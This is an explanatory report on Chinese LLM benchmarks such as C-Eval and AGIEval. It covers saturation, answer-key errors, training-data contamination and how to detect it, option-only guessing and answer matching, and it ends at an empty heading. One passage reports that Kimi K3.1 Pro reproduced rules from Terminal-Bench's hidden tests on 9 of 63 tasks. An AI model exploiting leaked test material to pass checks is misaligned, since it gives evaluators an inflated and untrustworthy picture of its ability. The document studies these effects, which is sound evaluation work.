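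V4-Pro makes 13% fewer errors than V4-Flash on C-Eval, similar to the reductions on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. But V4-Flash made so few errors on C-Eval that the reduction raises the score by only one point, compared with 5.2 on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 on SuperGPQA. C-Eval scores may therefore still rise as models improve, but the gain is now small enough to confuse with noise.

V4.1-Flash beats V4-Flash by 5.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 12.2 on SimpleQA Verified, but the two tie on C-Eval, and V4.1-Flash scores slightly lower on AGIEval. The older benchmarks may no longer detect the improvement, or the newer model may not have improved on Chinese school and professional exams.

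C-Eval still separates some models. Tencent tested four base models with about 300 billion to a trillion parameters, and their C-Eval scores ranged from 85.8% to 91.5%. That 5.7-point spread was wider than the spreads on MMLU-Pro (2.3 points) and MMLU (0.8 points). Small models still have plenty of room to improve. Alibaba reports 46.4% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

### Wrong answers in the key

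The highest score a model can realistically get is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. Suppose 2% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model knows 95% of the material. It loses marks when its correct answers don't match the key, and gains very few by choosing the same wrong letter as the key. Its score would be about 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%. A model that knew less could get the same score on a test with a perfect key.

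The error rate of C-Eval's answer key is unknown, but one model scored 95.0% in Tencent's table. This suggests that at most about 5% of the key's answers are wrong, unless the model had learned those wrong answers or made the same mistakes as the key. Zhong and colleagues give no error rate on AGIEval's project page.

The evidence is better for MMLU. Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of its questions by hand in 2024 to create MMLU-Redux, and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The errors include unclear questions and wrong keys. Yet DeepSeek's models score about the same on both versions. V4-Pro got 90.1% on MMLU and 90.8% on MMLU-Redux, and the older V3.2 got 87.8% and 87.5%. The two sets don't contain exactly the same questions, but such small differences suggest that a faulty key explains only a minor part of these models' remaining errors. This may not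 apply to C-Eval, whose key could be better or worse than MMLU's.

### Harder tests

LLM Stats has results for 17 models on C-Eval and 10 on AGIEval, compared with 119 on MMLU-Pro and 214 on GPQA. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions, and people with PhDs in the relevant field answer about 65% correctly. The site also has 75 results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions.

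Developers now also emphasise practical work when they report scores for assistants. The model card for Moonshot's *Kimi K3* covers GPQA Diamond (a selection of 198 GPQA questions), Humanity's Last Exam, and tests such as DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, in which a model writes software or uses a computer's command line. The page for Tencent's *Hy4 preview*, an assistant from August 2026, lists GPQA Diamond and four tests of programming or other practical tasks. Tencent still reports C-Eval for Hy4 flash Base, and Alibaba reports it even for its assistants.

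Some newer tests are also close to saturation. Hy4 preview scores 92.3% on GPQA Diamond. Because that test has only 198 questions, the 95% margin of error is 3.7 points, eight times as wide as on C-Eval's test split.

DeepSeek has added a test for base models that needs no questions. The company collected internal documents, private code and academic material, and measured how well each model predicts the text. The measure is bits per byte:

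BPB = −(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token)

Here *p*(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and *B* is the length of the text in bytes. A token with a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum and a token with a probability of one quarter adds two, so a lower result is better. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the new model had the lowest result on every set of texts, including those where it was compared with the much larger V4-Pro. Because the texts are private, other developers are unlikely to have trained on them, but outsiders can't repeat the test. DeepSeek compared only its own models because commercial interfaces don't provide the probabilities the calculation needs.

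Tencent also ran a blind comparison in which 163 of its own experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks. Tencent reports that Hy4 preview won 46.8% of the comparisons with GLM 5.3, a rival Chinese model, and lost 40.4%, which is 95 wins and 82 losses. The lead of 13 tasks is about as large as its standard error, √177 ≈ 13.3, so the trial doesn't show which model is better.

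## How much do scores owe to questions seen in training?

Exam questions circulate online long before anyone tests a model on them, so a model's training data may include the questions, with or without their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorised an answer gets the mark without the knowledge that the question tests, so its score overstates how well it would do on a new exam. The effect varies a great deal. In the most detailed study of C-Eval, contamination may have added about six points to one model's score and nothing to another's.

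### How exam questions get into training data

Most contamination is probably accidental. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a free archive that adds about 20 terabytes of web pages a month, and nobody reads it in full. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) traces matches between benchmarks and web text to several causes. A question's original web page may still be online, a quiz site or another dataset may have copied the benchmark, or a paper may print a question as an example, as the C-Eval paper does with the Lorenz curve item and its answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds deliberate cheating, teaching materials, and the question-and-answer sets that developers use to train assistants.

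Test questions can also enter training data through an outside supplier. BAAI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, found all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in the training data of its Aquila2-34B model. They were in a mathematics dataset of over two million items that a regular partner had recommended. The partner had removed duplicates and checked quality, but had not looked for test questions. BAAI withdrew the model's GSM8K score and began searching the rest of its two trillion training tokens, where it had so far found nothing from MMLU or CMMLU. It did not mention C-Eval, so this case doesn't show whether the model's C-Eval score was affected.

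Answers in the training data matter more than questions because training adjusts the model to predict each next token. If a page contains only the question, the wording becomes more familiar, but the model still has to find the answer. If the answer comes straight after the question, training raises the probability of that answer in that position, which is what the benchmark measures. A mock paper with its key on the last page probably has an effect somewhere in between, since the answer letters are far from the questions.

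### What the two designs protect against

C-Eval relies on mock papers and keeps its test answers private. Withholding the answers protects against crawlers that copy the benchmark, but it doesn't remove the original mock papers or their answer keys from the web.

AGIEval has neither protection. Zhong and colleagues offer all of version 1.1 for download, with each answer stored beside its question. Others have reposted parts of it. One copy on Hugging Face, *agieval-jec-qa-ca*, has 999 of the Chinese law case questions, each with its correct option.

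AGIEval's law questions are especially likely to have been seen in training because they come from the training set of JEC-QA, which Zhong, Xiao and colleagues published in 2019 so that others could train models on it. A developer who does so contaminates AGIEval even without using AGIEval's own files. The risk is less obvious for the algebra questions, which come from AQuA-RAT. Many of its problems are light rewrites of others, so a test question may closely resemble one in the public training set.

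However, a model doesn't necessarily memorise questions that are publicly available. The law questions had been public for more than three years when GPT-4 was tested on them, yet they were among its weakest tasks.

### Searching the web for C-Eval's questions

Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, checked six multiple-choice benchmarks, including C-Eval's validation split. They had no access to the models' training data, so they searched for the questions online, in four steps:

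1. They combined each question with its correct answer to make a search query. The query for the Lorenz curve item would be the full sentence ending "the larger the Gini coefficient, and the more unequal the income", in Chinese.
2. They ran the query through the Bing search engine.
3. They checked whether Common Crawl's index listed the pages that Bing found.
4. They compared the page with the query using METEOR, a measure that counts shared words, tolerates different word forms and penalises changes of order. A question counted as contaminated if its score was above 0.75, which means roughly that three-quarters of its words appeared close together on the page. (An appendix gives the threshold as 0.8.)

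Bing found 618 of C-Eval's 1,346 validation questions, and 616 of those, or 45.8% of the validation set, were also in Common Crawl. For 547 of the 616, the page included the answer. C-Eval's rate was the highest of the six benchmarks, compared with 29.1% for MMLU and 1.1% for WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles that people wrote from scratch.

Huang and colleagues hoped that using Word and PDF files as sources would keep most questions out of training data, but this result suggests otherwise. Some of the pages may be copies of C-Eval rather than its sources, because the search covered pages up to October 2023, five months after C-Eval's release. But the team split each subject's questions at random, so the source pages should include test questions about as often as validation questions. If the 45.8% rate applied to the test split, about 5,600 of its questions would be online, many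 with answers, even though C-Eval keeps its test answers private.

Li and colleagues then tested five small models with five worked examples in the prompt, and compared their accuracy on clean and contaminated questions.

| Model | Clean | All contaminated | Contaminated, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 67.2 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.2 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.9 |
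| Mistral 7B | 47.2 | 45.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 31.4 | 33.4 | 33.6 |

Yi 6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 14 points higher on questions whose answers were online than on clean ones. With about 730 clean questions and 547 with answers online, that gap has a standard error of 2.4 points, so chance can't explain it. Qwen's 6.7-point gap is probably real too. The gaps for the other three models are small enough to be noise.

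The published percentages also imply that, of the 69 questions that were online without answers, Yi got roughly 71% right, Qwen 52%, Mistral 41% and Baichuan2 38%. Three of the four models scored lower on these questions than on clean ones. With so few questions, the standard error is about six points, but the results give no sign that seeing a question without its answer helped.

How much could exposure have raised Yi's overall score? Combining the two groups gives:

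- Clean questions: 730 at 67.2%
- Contaminated questions: 616 at 80.0%
- All questions: (730 × 67.2 + 616 × 80.0) / 1,346 = 73.1%

If Yi had done only as well on the contaminated questions as on the clean ones, it would have scored 67.2%, so contamination may have added about six points. The same calculation gives 2.5 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Baichuan2. Contamination explains only part of Yi's lead over Qwen, which was about 14 points overall and 11 on clean questions alone.

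These estimates could be too high or too low. Developers filter Common Crawl heavily, so they may not have trained on a page that appears in it. They also use private sources that no search engine covers, so some of the "clean" questions may have been in the training data.

### Are copied questions simply easier?

The calculation assumes that clean and contaminated questions are equally difficult, but they may not be. Teachers tend to reuse standard questions on central topics, which a well-prepared candidate is most likely to get right. Yi might do better on these questions even if it had never seen them.

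Mistral and Llama-2 provide a partial check because they were trained mainly on English text and are less likely to have seen Chinese mock papers. If the copied questions were easier for all models, these two should also do better on them. Llama-2 scored about two points higher on the copied questions, and Mistral scored one point lower. Mistral's result counts for more because it scored well above the 25% chance level. Llama-2 was so close to chance that easier questions might not have helped it much.

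The comparison with Mistral is inconclusive because a question about a famous event in Chinese history may be easy for a model trained on a lot of Chinese text and hard for one that wasn't. Such a question would favour Yi over Mistral without any memorisation. Baichuan2 may be a better comparison, since it was also trained on plenty of Chinese text. It gained only 3.8 points on the questions with answers online, about ten points less than Yi, and general familiarity with Chinese does not easily explain that difference. The most likely reason is that Yi's training data contained more of these questions, or repeated them more often.

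On the English benchmarks, Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage on contaminated MMLU questions, but most models did gain on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, and ARC, which tests school science. Larger models seemed to gain more. On ARC, the 70B version of Llama-2 scored 10.8 points higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones, compared with 5.7 points for the 7B version.

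### Detecting exposure by shuffling the options

*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a second method, which needs no web search. It relies on the order of the options in a multiple-choice question usually being arbitrary. Four options can appear in 4! = 24 orders. A model that has never seen the question should assign none of these a much higher probability than the rest, while a model that has memorised it should assign a higher probability to the order in its training data.

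The test feeds the question to the model with its four answer options in all 24 possible orders and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each version. It flags the question if the original order has the highest total, which should happen by chance for one question in 24, or 4.2%. For a C-Eval question about why farming developed fastest in the state of Qin during the Warring States period, the original order had the highest total with Qwen2-7B but not with LLaMA2-7B.

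If someone shuffled the options before training, the memorised order is unknown. A second version of the method therefore checks whether the most probable of the 24 possible orders is an outlier.

To check the method, Ni and colleagues took 1,000 questions, trained a model on half of them, and tried to identify that half.

| Test | Passes through the questions | Correctly sorted, original order | Correctly sorted, any order |
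|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA2-7B | 1 | 71.0% | 51.4% |
| MMLU, LLaMA2-7B | 10 | 90.9% | 80.3% |
| CMMLU, Qwen2-7B | 1 | 60.3% | 49.5% |
| CMMLU, Qwen2-7B | 10 | 97.4% | 84.8% |

The first version works well after several training passes. The second is no better than chance after one pass, and its results imply that it wrongly flags between about 16% and 27% of questions outside the trained half. The first version also wrongly flagged about 20% of these MMLU questions, far above the expected 4.2%. LLaMA2 may have seen some of them in its original training, and some have options in a natural order, such as rising numbers, that a model would rate as more likely even without having seen the question.

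The team then tested 35 open models. On C-Eval, the five with the highest risk of leakage were all from Alibaba: Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen1.5-32B, Qwen1.5-14B and Qwen2-7B. GLM4-9B and MiniCPM3-4B had the lowest risk on C-Eval, CMMLU and MMLU. The ranking uses the less reliable second version, so the order is more informative than any single model's percentage. The evidence is stronger for CMB, a Chinese medical exam benchmark. The first version flagged 42% of its questions for Qwen2-72B, whereas chance would produce less than 1%, because the five options in each question can be ordered in 120 ways.

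The method never uses the correct answer. It can show that a model has probably seen a question and its options, but not that the model saw the answer key or gained any marks from it. Researchers can also reword the questions to see whether scores fall, as Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) did in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*.

### What happens when researchers leak a test on purpose

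Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by deliberately leaking questions to a model and testing it on the same questions before and after exposure. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave four small models extra training on increasing amounts of benchmark material. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 7B on MMLU, on AQuA-RAT (the source of AGIEval's algebra task) and on C3, a Chinese reading test.

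| Extra training data | MMLU | AQuA-RAT | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 14.2 | 37.7 |
| MMLU's training set | 51.6 | 25.6 | 78.1 |
| Training sets of all the benchmarks | 52.2 | 33.5 | 78.3 |
| The same, in the format of the test prompts | 56.0 | 35.4 | 78.6 |
| The same, plus the test questions and answers | 96.3 | 63.8 | 98.6 |

The model scored 96.3% on MMLU after training on the test questions and answers, compared with 64.5% for the much larger LLaMA-65B without extra training. GPT-Neo, the smallest model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored only 52.3% after the same training on test data, which is consistent with larger models memorising better. Scores rose less on AQuA-RAT than on MMLU, perhaps because the model had to write out its reasoning first, which makes a memorised answer harder to use.

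The C3 column is more surprising, because training on MMLU's training set, which contains English questions from other benchmarks, doubled the model's score on a Chinese test. LLaMA-2 can't have learned much Chinese from those questions, so it must mostly have learned how to handle multiple-choice questions. Practice on similar questions can therefore produce a large gain without contamination, and a search for copied C-Eval questions would not detect it. Competition for leaderboard places gives developers a reason to train models this way.

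Training on the benchmarks' training sets also made LLaMA-2 worse at other tasks. Its score on a programming test fell from 26.8% to 8.5%, and its summaries of news articles became almost useless. Zhou and colleagues point out that they trained the models on leaked material alone, whereas in ordinary pretraining it would be a tiny fraction of the text. Their results therefore show what leakage can do at its worst, but are weak evidence of its usual effect.

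Later experiments are closer to normal practice. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored on six mathematics and science benchmarks after further training. The model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks. It averaged 61.2% after training on 1.2 million clean examples, so a large amount of clean data raised scores more than including the benchmarks in a small dataset did.

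It also matters when a model sees the questions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions early in pretraining and then continued with ordinary text. The advantage faded as training went on. After five times as much text as developers usually consider efficient for a model of that size, the advantage was still detectable on questions the model had seen 144 times and on those it had seen least often, but not on those in between. The paper attributes this pattern to differences between the groups of questions. A mock exam that appears on one or two web pages therefore probably has little lasting effect, unless it turns up again late in training.

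### How much does it matter for current models?

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four current base models on 20 benchmarks, including AGIEval's English tasks. They gave each model a few worked examples and a question, then let it keep writing after answering. Base models often continue by inventing more questions in the same style. If a model instead reproduced another question from the test set, with all the options and the right answer, the team counted that question as leaked. The match had to be exact apart from capital letters and spacing.

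The team also recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong. The last column below instead shows the model's estimated accuracy on only the AGIEval questions it did not reproduce.

| Base model | Questions reproduced | Score | Score with those marked wrong | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 3.8% | 79.4 | 75.7 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.9% | 77.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
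| Hy3-preview | 1.6% | 75.7 | 74.1 | 75.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.9% | 73.7 | 72.9 | 73.5 |

Marking every leaked question wrong is too severe, because a model that scores 79% would have answered most of them correctly anyway. The last column is fairer. It suggests that the leakage the team could detect added less than one point to any model's AGIEval score, and it leaves the four models in the same order.

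Leakage was much worse on some other tests. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from Baidu, reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 6.9% of MMLU. Across all 20 benchmarks, marking leaked questions wrong moved the model from first place to last. A model that can recite most of a test has very likely seen the rest too, so its accuracy on the remaining questions is not a fair measure of its ability.

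The method can miss contamination. A model may not reproduce a question unprompted even if it has memorised the answer, and AGIEval's long reading passages make an exact match less likely. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no leaked questions doesn't prove that the training data was clean. They didn't test C-Eval or AGIEval's Chinese tasks, so there is no similar estimate for the C-Eval scores of around 93% that developers now report. Contamination can't raise scores that high by as much, but the best models are so close that half a point gained from it could change their ranking.

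The newer tests of practical work have the same weakness. In Terminal-Bench, hidden tests check whether a model has completed a task on a computer. Qin and colleagues found rules from those hidden tests in the output of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63 tasks, although the model's instructions did not contain them. The earlier Kimi K3 produced such rules on one task.

### Remedies and their costs

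Withholding the answers, as C-Eval does, is the simplest defence, but it makes the test less convenient. Li and colleagues observe that independent evaluation platforms can't mark the private split, so they use the validation split, where the risk of contamination is higher. The protection has also weakened over time, because a model that scores 93% can produce a mostly correct answer key for the test questions, and another developer could train on it without seeing the official one.

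Developers can instead block the websites that a benchmark came from. MMLU provides a list of addresses to block, but Li and colleagues found that using it would have prevented only 1.5% of the contamination they detected. Blocking every listed site in full would have prevented 21%, and the rest had spread to other sites.

Adding new questions, as AGIEval's version 1.1 did, means new scores can't be compared with older ones. Models are less likely to have seen the new questions in training, but only for a while. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks to repositories, forums and other datasets, which is a particular problem for developers who often refresh their training data. Writing questions from scratch worked well for WinoGrande, but an exam-style benchmark would then no longer be based on a recognised exam or have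 the scores of people who took it.

Li, Wong and colleagues designed *C2LEVA* (2024) to limit how much models gain from having seen test questions in training. The benchmark has 22 tasks in English and Chinese, and they tested 15 models on it. They are automating the construction of test sets so that they can replace questions more easily, and have added an active method of protecting the data. They concede that this method is simple and may distort the results, and that C2LEVA still lacks several important tasks.

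Developers could also check their own training data and publish what they find, as Zhou et al. and Qin et al. recommend. A common method is to search for any run of 13 words or tokens that appears in both a test question and the training text. This would have found the GSM8K questions in BAAI's data with little effort, but it would miss a teacher's paraphrase or a translation of a mock exam question.

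## Can a model pick the right option without knowing the answer?

A model can get a multiple-choice question right without knowing the answer or having seen the question in training, because the right answer is one of the options. It only has to recognise that answer or reject the others. On English benchmarks, models often pick the right option even when testers hide the question. There is less evidence on Chinese exam questions, but the options alone gave small Chinese models from 2023 very little help.

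### How the options help

C-Eval's question about the Lorenz curve shows how elimination works. Each option pairs a larger or smaller Gini coefficient with more or less equal incomes. Suppose a candidate has forgotten what a Lorenz curve is but remembers that a higher Gini coefficient means more inequality. The candidate can reject B and C, which contradict this, and guess between A and D. This raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 50%.

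Candidates can also work backwards. In C-Eval's question about mixing an acid with an alkali, someone who can't set up the equation can test each ratio instead. For 9:1, nine litres of the acid contain 0.09 moles of hydrogen ions, and one litre of the alkali contains 0.1 moles of hydroxide ions. Mixing them leaves 0.01 moles of hydroxide in ten litres. That is 0.001 moles per litre, which gives the required pH of 11, so 9:1 is correct.

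Other clues have nothing to do with the subject. The right option may be the only one that fits the question's grammar, or it may stand out from the rest. AGIEval's LSAT questions contain a few clues of this kind, because Wang and colleagues repeated a wrong option to make five wherever a question had only four. Since only one option can be right, a candidate can reject both copies and choose among the other three, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 33%.

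A simple model shows how much guessing can matter. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate *g*, its expected score is:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

GPT-4's zero-shot score on C-Eval was 66.4%. If it guessed at random among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 55% of the answers. If it could always narrow those questions to two options before guessing, it knew about 33%. For a score of 93%, the same assumptions give 91% and 86%, so guessing creates less uncertainty at high scores.

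*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) suggests that benchmarks could deduct marks for wrong answers, as some exams do, and let models abstain. With four options, deducting one-third of a mark makes a random guess worth nothing on average. A model that can rule out two wrong options still gains a third of a mark on average by guessing, so the penalty discourages blind guessing more than elimination. C-Eval and AGIEval don't deduct marks for wrong answers.

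### Reading questions without the passage

Zhong and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on the SAT English questions without their passages, using all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | Zero-shot, answer only | Zero-shot, with reasoning | Few-shot, answer only | Few-shot, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 48.5 |
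| ChatGPT | 44.2 | 45.6 | 53.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.0 | 25.2 | 63.6 | 62.6 |

All but one of these scores are well above the 25% chance level. A question and its options often reveal what the passage was about, so a model can choose the most plausible statement. The test can't distinguish this kind of guessing from other possible causes of the high scores, such as earlier exposure to the questions.

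The exception is GPT-4's 25.2% when it had to reason without examples. Zhong and colleagues do not explain this drop in their main text. The more likely cause is that GPT-4 did not choose an option because the passage was missing. If it first wrote an explanation of why the question was unanswerable, its final reply could easily contain no letter and score nothing. If GPT-4 had left half the questions unanswered and answered the rest with its usual 51% accuracy, it would have scored about 25%. Alternatively, reasoning may have led it to wrong answers, perhaps because it invented a passage and relied on it.

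The other results fit this explanation. With examples, reasoning lowered GPT-4's score by only one point, probably because the examples showed that every question needs an answer. Examples also raised its answer-only score by 12.6 points when the passages were missing, but made no difference when they were included. If GPT-4 did decline to answer, it got its worst score for giving the most sensible response to questions that were impossible to answer.

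### Answering from the options alone

Hiding the question is a harder test than hiding the passage. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models (Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) the answer options from MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag but not the questions. The prompts included worked examples. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may give the answer away.

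The team then tested whether memorised answers were the cause. It showed the models the question with the right answer in all four positions, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and almost no model beat the baseline. The team also asked Llama 2 to guess the missing ARC question and then answer it. In 43 cases, the guessed question was answerable and led to the right option, and in 42% of those it had the same meaning as the original.

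These were fairly weak models by current standards. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every model scored well above chance without seeing the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Written reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the model saw the question, but in only 15 when it didn't.

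Some of the models' reasoning was superficial. The options for one ARC question, about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, Gemini chose the bottle.

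More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When they guessed a question and chose the right option, the guess matched the original in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU. These strategies require knowledge, so a high score without the question doesn't prove that the benchmark is faulty. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, although these models' reasoning passed three standard consistency checks.

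A third approach is to train a model to find clues in the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on options and answers without the questions, then tested it on options it had not seen.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
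| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |

These results show how many clues the options contain, but not how much ordinary models use them. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which made the questions harder than MMLU's but the right answers easier to spot from the options alone. Most wrong options in C-Eval and AGIEval come from exams or practice papers, so the two benchmarks are probably closer to MMLU in this respect.

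The best evidence for AGIEval comes from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which audited 12 English benchmarks. Its sample included AQuA-RAT and SAT mathematics questions, both credited to Zhong and colleagues. *BenchMarker* flagged a question as having a shortcut if a panel of three strong models chose the right option without seeing the question and the question they inferred did not match the original. Some questions must have been flagged because of lucky guesses. When ten models answered the full questions, their average accuracy on AQuA-RAT was 75% for flagged items and 76% for the rest. On SAT mathematics it was 77% and 78%. Shortcuts therefore did little to raise scores on these two tasks, where a model usually has to calculate the answer.

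### Rewording Chinese exam questions

The closest evidence for Chinese exams comes from M3KE. Liu and colleagues tested six Chinese chat models with six to seven billion parameters on its items. They altered the items by removing the question, shuffling the options, having GPT-4 reword the question, or combining rewording with shuffling. The table gives the results for social science.

| Model | Original | No question | Options shuffled | Question reworded | Reworded and shuffled |
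|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM1-6B | 36.5 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 31.5 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 53.2 | 28.9 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 38.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 57.2 | 28.4 | 55.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| InternLM-7B | 58.6 | 29.4 | 54.6 | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59.9 | 27.8 | 54.1 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 61.2 | 30.5 | 56.9 | 42.4 | 40.9 |

Without the question, the models scored between 23.5% and 31.1% across all subject areas and school levels. That is close to chance, so these models evidently needed the question. Stronger models might not need it, since Balepur and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models tended to score higher when given only the options.

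Liu and colleagues suspected that ChatGLM1 had been trained on similar questions, because in natural science and at high school level it scored slightly higher without the question (about 28%) than with it (about 26%). But this is weak evidence of memorisation. Scores this low suggest that the model was guessing in both cases, so removing the question would make little difference.

Shuffling the options usually cost less than six points, and never more than 9.3. Rewording the questions cost far more, up to 26.4 points for Baichuan2 in social science. There are at least three possible reasons:

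- **Memorised text:** the model learned to connect the original wording with the answer, and the new wording broke the connection.
- **Brittle reading:** the model knew the subject but was easily confused by an unfamiliar phrasing.
- **Altered questions:** GPT-4 changed the meaning, so the official answer was no longer right.

The shuffling results rule out memorisation of the answer letters alone, because a model that had learned only the letters would have lost most of its marks when they changed. A model could still have memorised the text of the answers.

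Liu and colleagues describe no check that the reworded questions kept their meaning, and a small change in wording can change which answer is correct. In C-Eval's question about the comatose patient, for example, the correct answer is the treatment that is not appropriate. If a rewording dropped the "not", that answer would become the only wrong option. Questions on law and political theory are also vulnerable to rewording, because the answer may depend on an exact official term.

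In social science, rewording cut Baichuan2's lead over chance from 34.9 points to 8.5, a loss of 76%, and ChatGLM2's from 28.2 points to 16.4, a loss of 42%. This difference gives a rough limit on how much altered questions can explain. If an altered question reduces every model to guessing, all models should lose about the same share of their lead. Altered questions could then explain a loss of up to about 42%. The rest of Baichuan2's loss must come from something about the model, either memorised text or sensitivity to wording.

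To distinguish memorisation from brittle reading, researchers could reword unpublished questions and have subject experts check the new versions. A model that scored lower on the new versions would be a brittle reader, since it couldn't have memorised the originals.

### Reordering C-Eval's options

Huang and colleagues ran their own reordering test on C-Eval. They put each question's options in five random orders and tested three models on each version, with no examples in the prompt. ChatGPT averaged 50.5%, ChatGLM-6B 38.8% and ChatGLM2-6B 45.9%. The variances were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, so a typical score was less than one percentage point from the model's average. With the original order, ChatGPT had scored 51.0% and ChatGLM-6B 38.9%, close to their averages in this test, which also suggests that neither relied on memorised answer letters.

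This is reassuring about total scores, but not necessarily about individual answers. A model could change many of its answers when the order changes and still gain about as many marks as it loses. To show whether this happened, the researchers would need to report how often a model chose the same option in all five versions.

Changing the content of the options is a stricter test. Researchers have done this with medical questions by replacing the right option with "none of the others". The model can no longer recognise the right answer and has to reject the remaining three. In the Lorenz item, it would have to know that B, C and D are all false. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model had been relying on recognition. Balepur and colleagues note that phrases such as "none of the above" can bias models regardless of the question.

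### Asking for the answer instead

The simplest way to stop a model from using clues in the options is to remove them. Chandak and colleagues propose a method they call answer matching, in which the model answers in its own words and a second model compares that answer with the official one. The second model only has to check whether the two answers mean the same thing, not solve the problem itself.

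They tested the method on the hardest problems from MATH, because a program can already check free answers there by fixed rules and another team had written a multiple-choice version. For each way of marking Qwen2.5-7B's answers, they measured agreement with the rule-based marks using Scott's π:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of answers on which the two sets of marks agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

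| Marking method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the official answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching with the official answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching with the official answer | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with rule-based marking, the model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer without the options. This result is for one small model on difficult mathematics, where working backwards from the options is often easy. The gap may be narrower for questions that depend on a single fact. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the team marked free answers by hand and found that answer matching agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another.

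Many exam questions are harder to ask without their options. The comatose patient question would have no single answer, because many treatments would be inappropriate. The silicosis question could stand alone, but a model might reply "under 5 micrometres", and the matcher would have to decide whether that is close enough to 1–2. Chandak and colleagues recommend leaving out or rewriting questions that are not specific enough.

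Balepur and colleagues suggest a second alternative: keep the options, but require the model to justify its choice. A marker could then catch a lucky guess, and give partial credit for a sensible argument that leads to the wrong option. But someone has to mark the justifications, and models can write convincing ones for answers they reached in another way.

The choice of format also depends on what people use models for. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations involved evaluating or comparing something the user supplied. Nearly all the others asked the model to write something new, an ability that multiple-choice tests don't measure directly.

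### Is multiple choice good enough for rankings?

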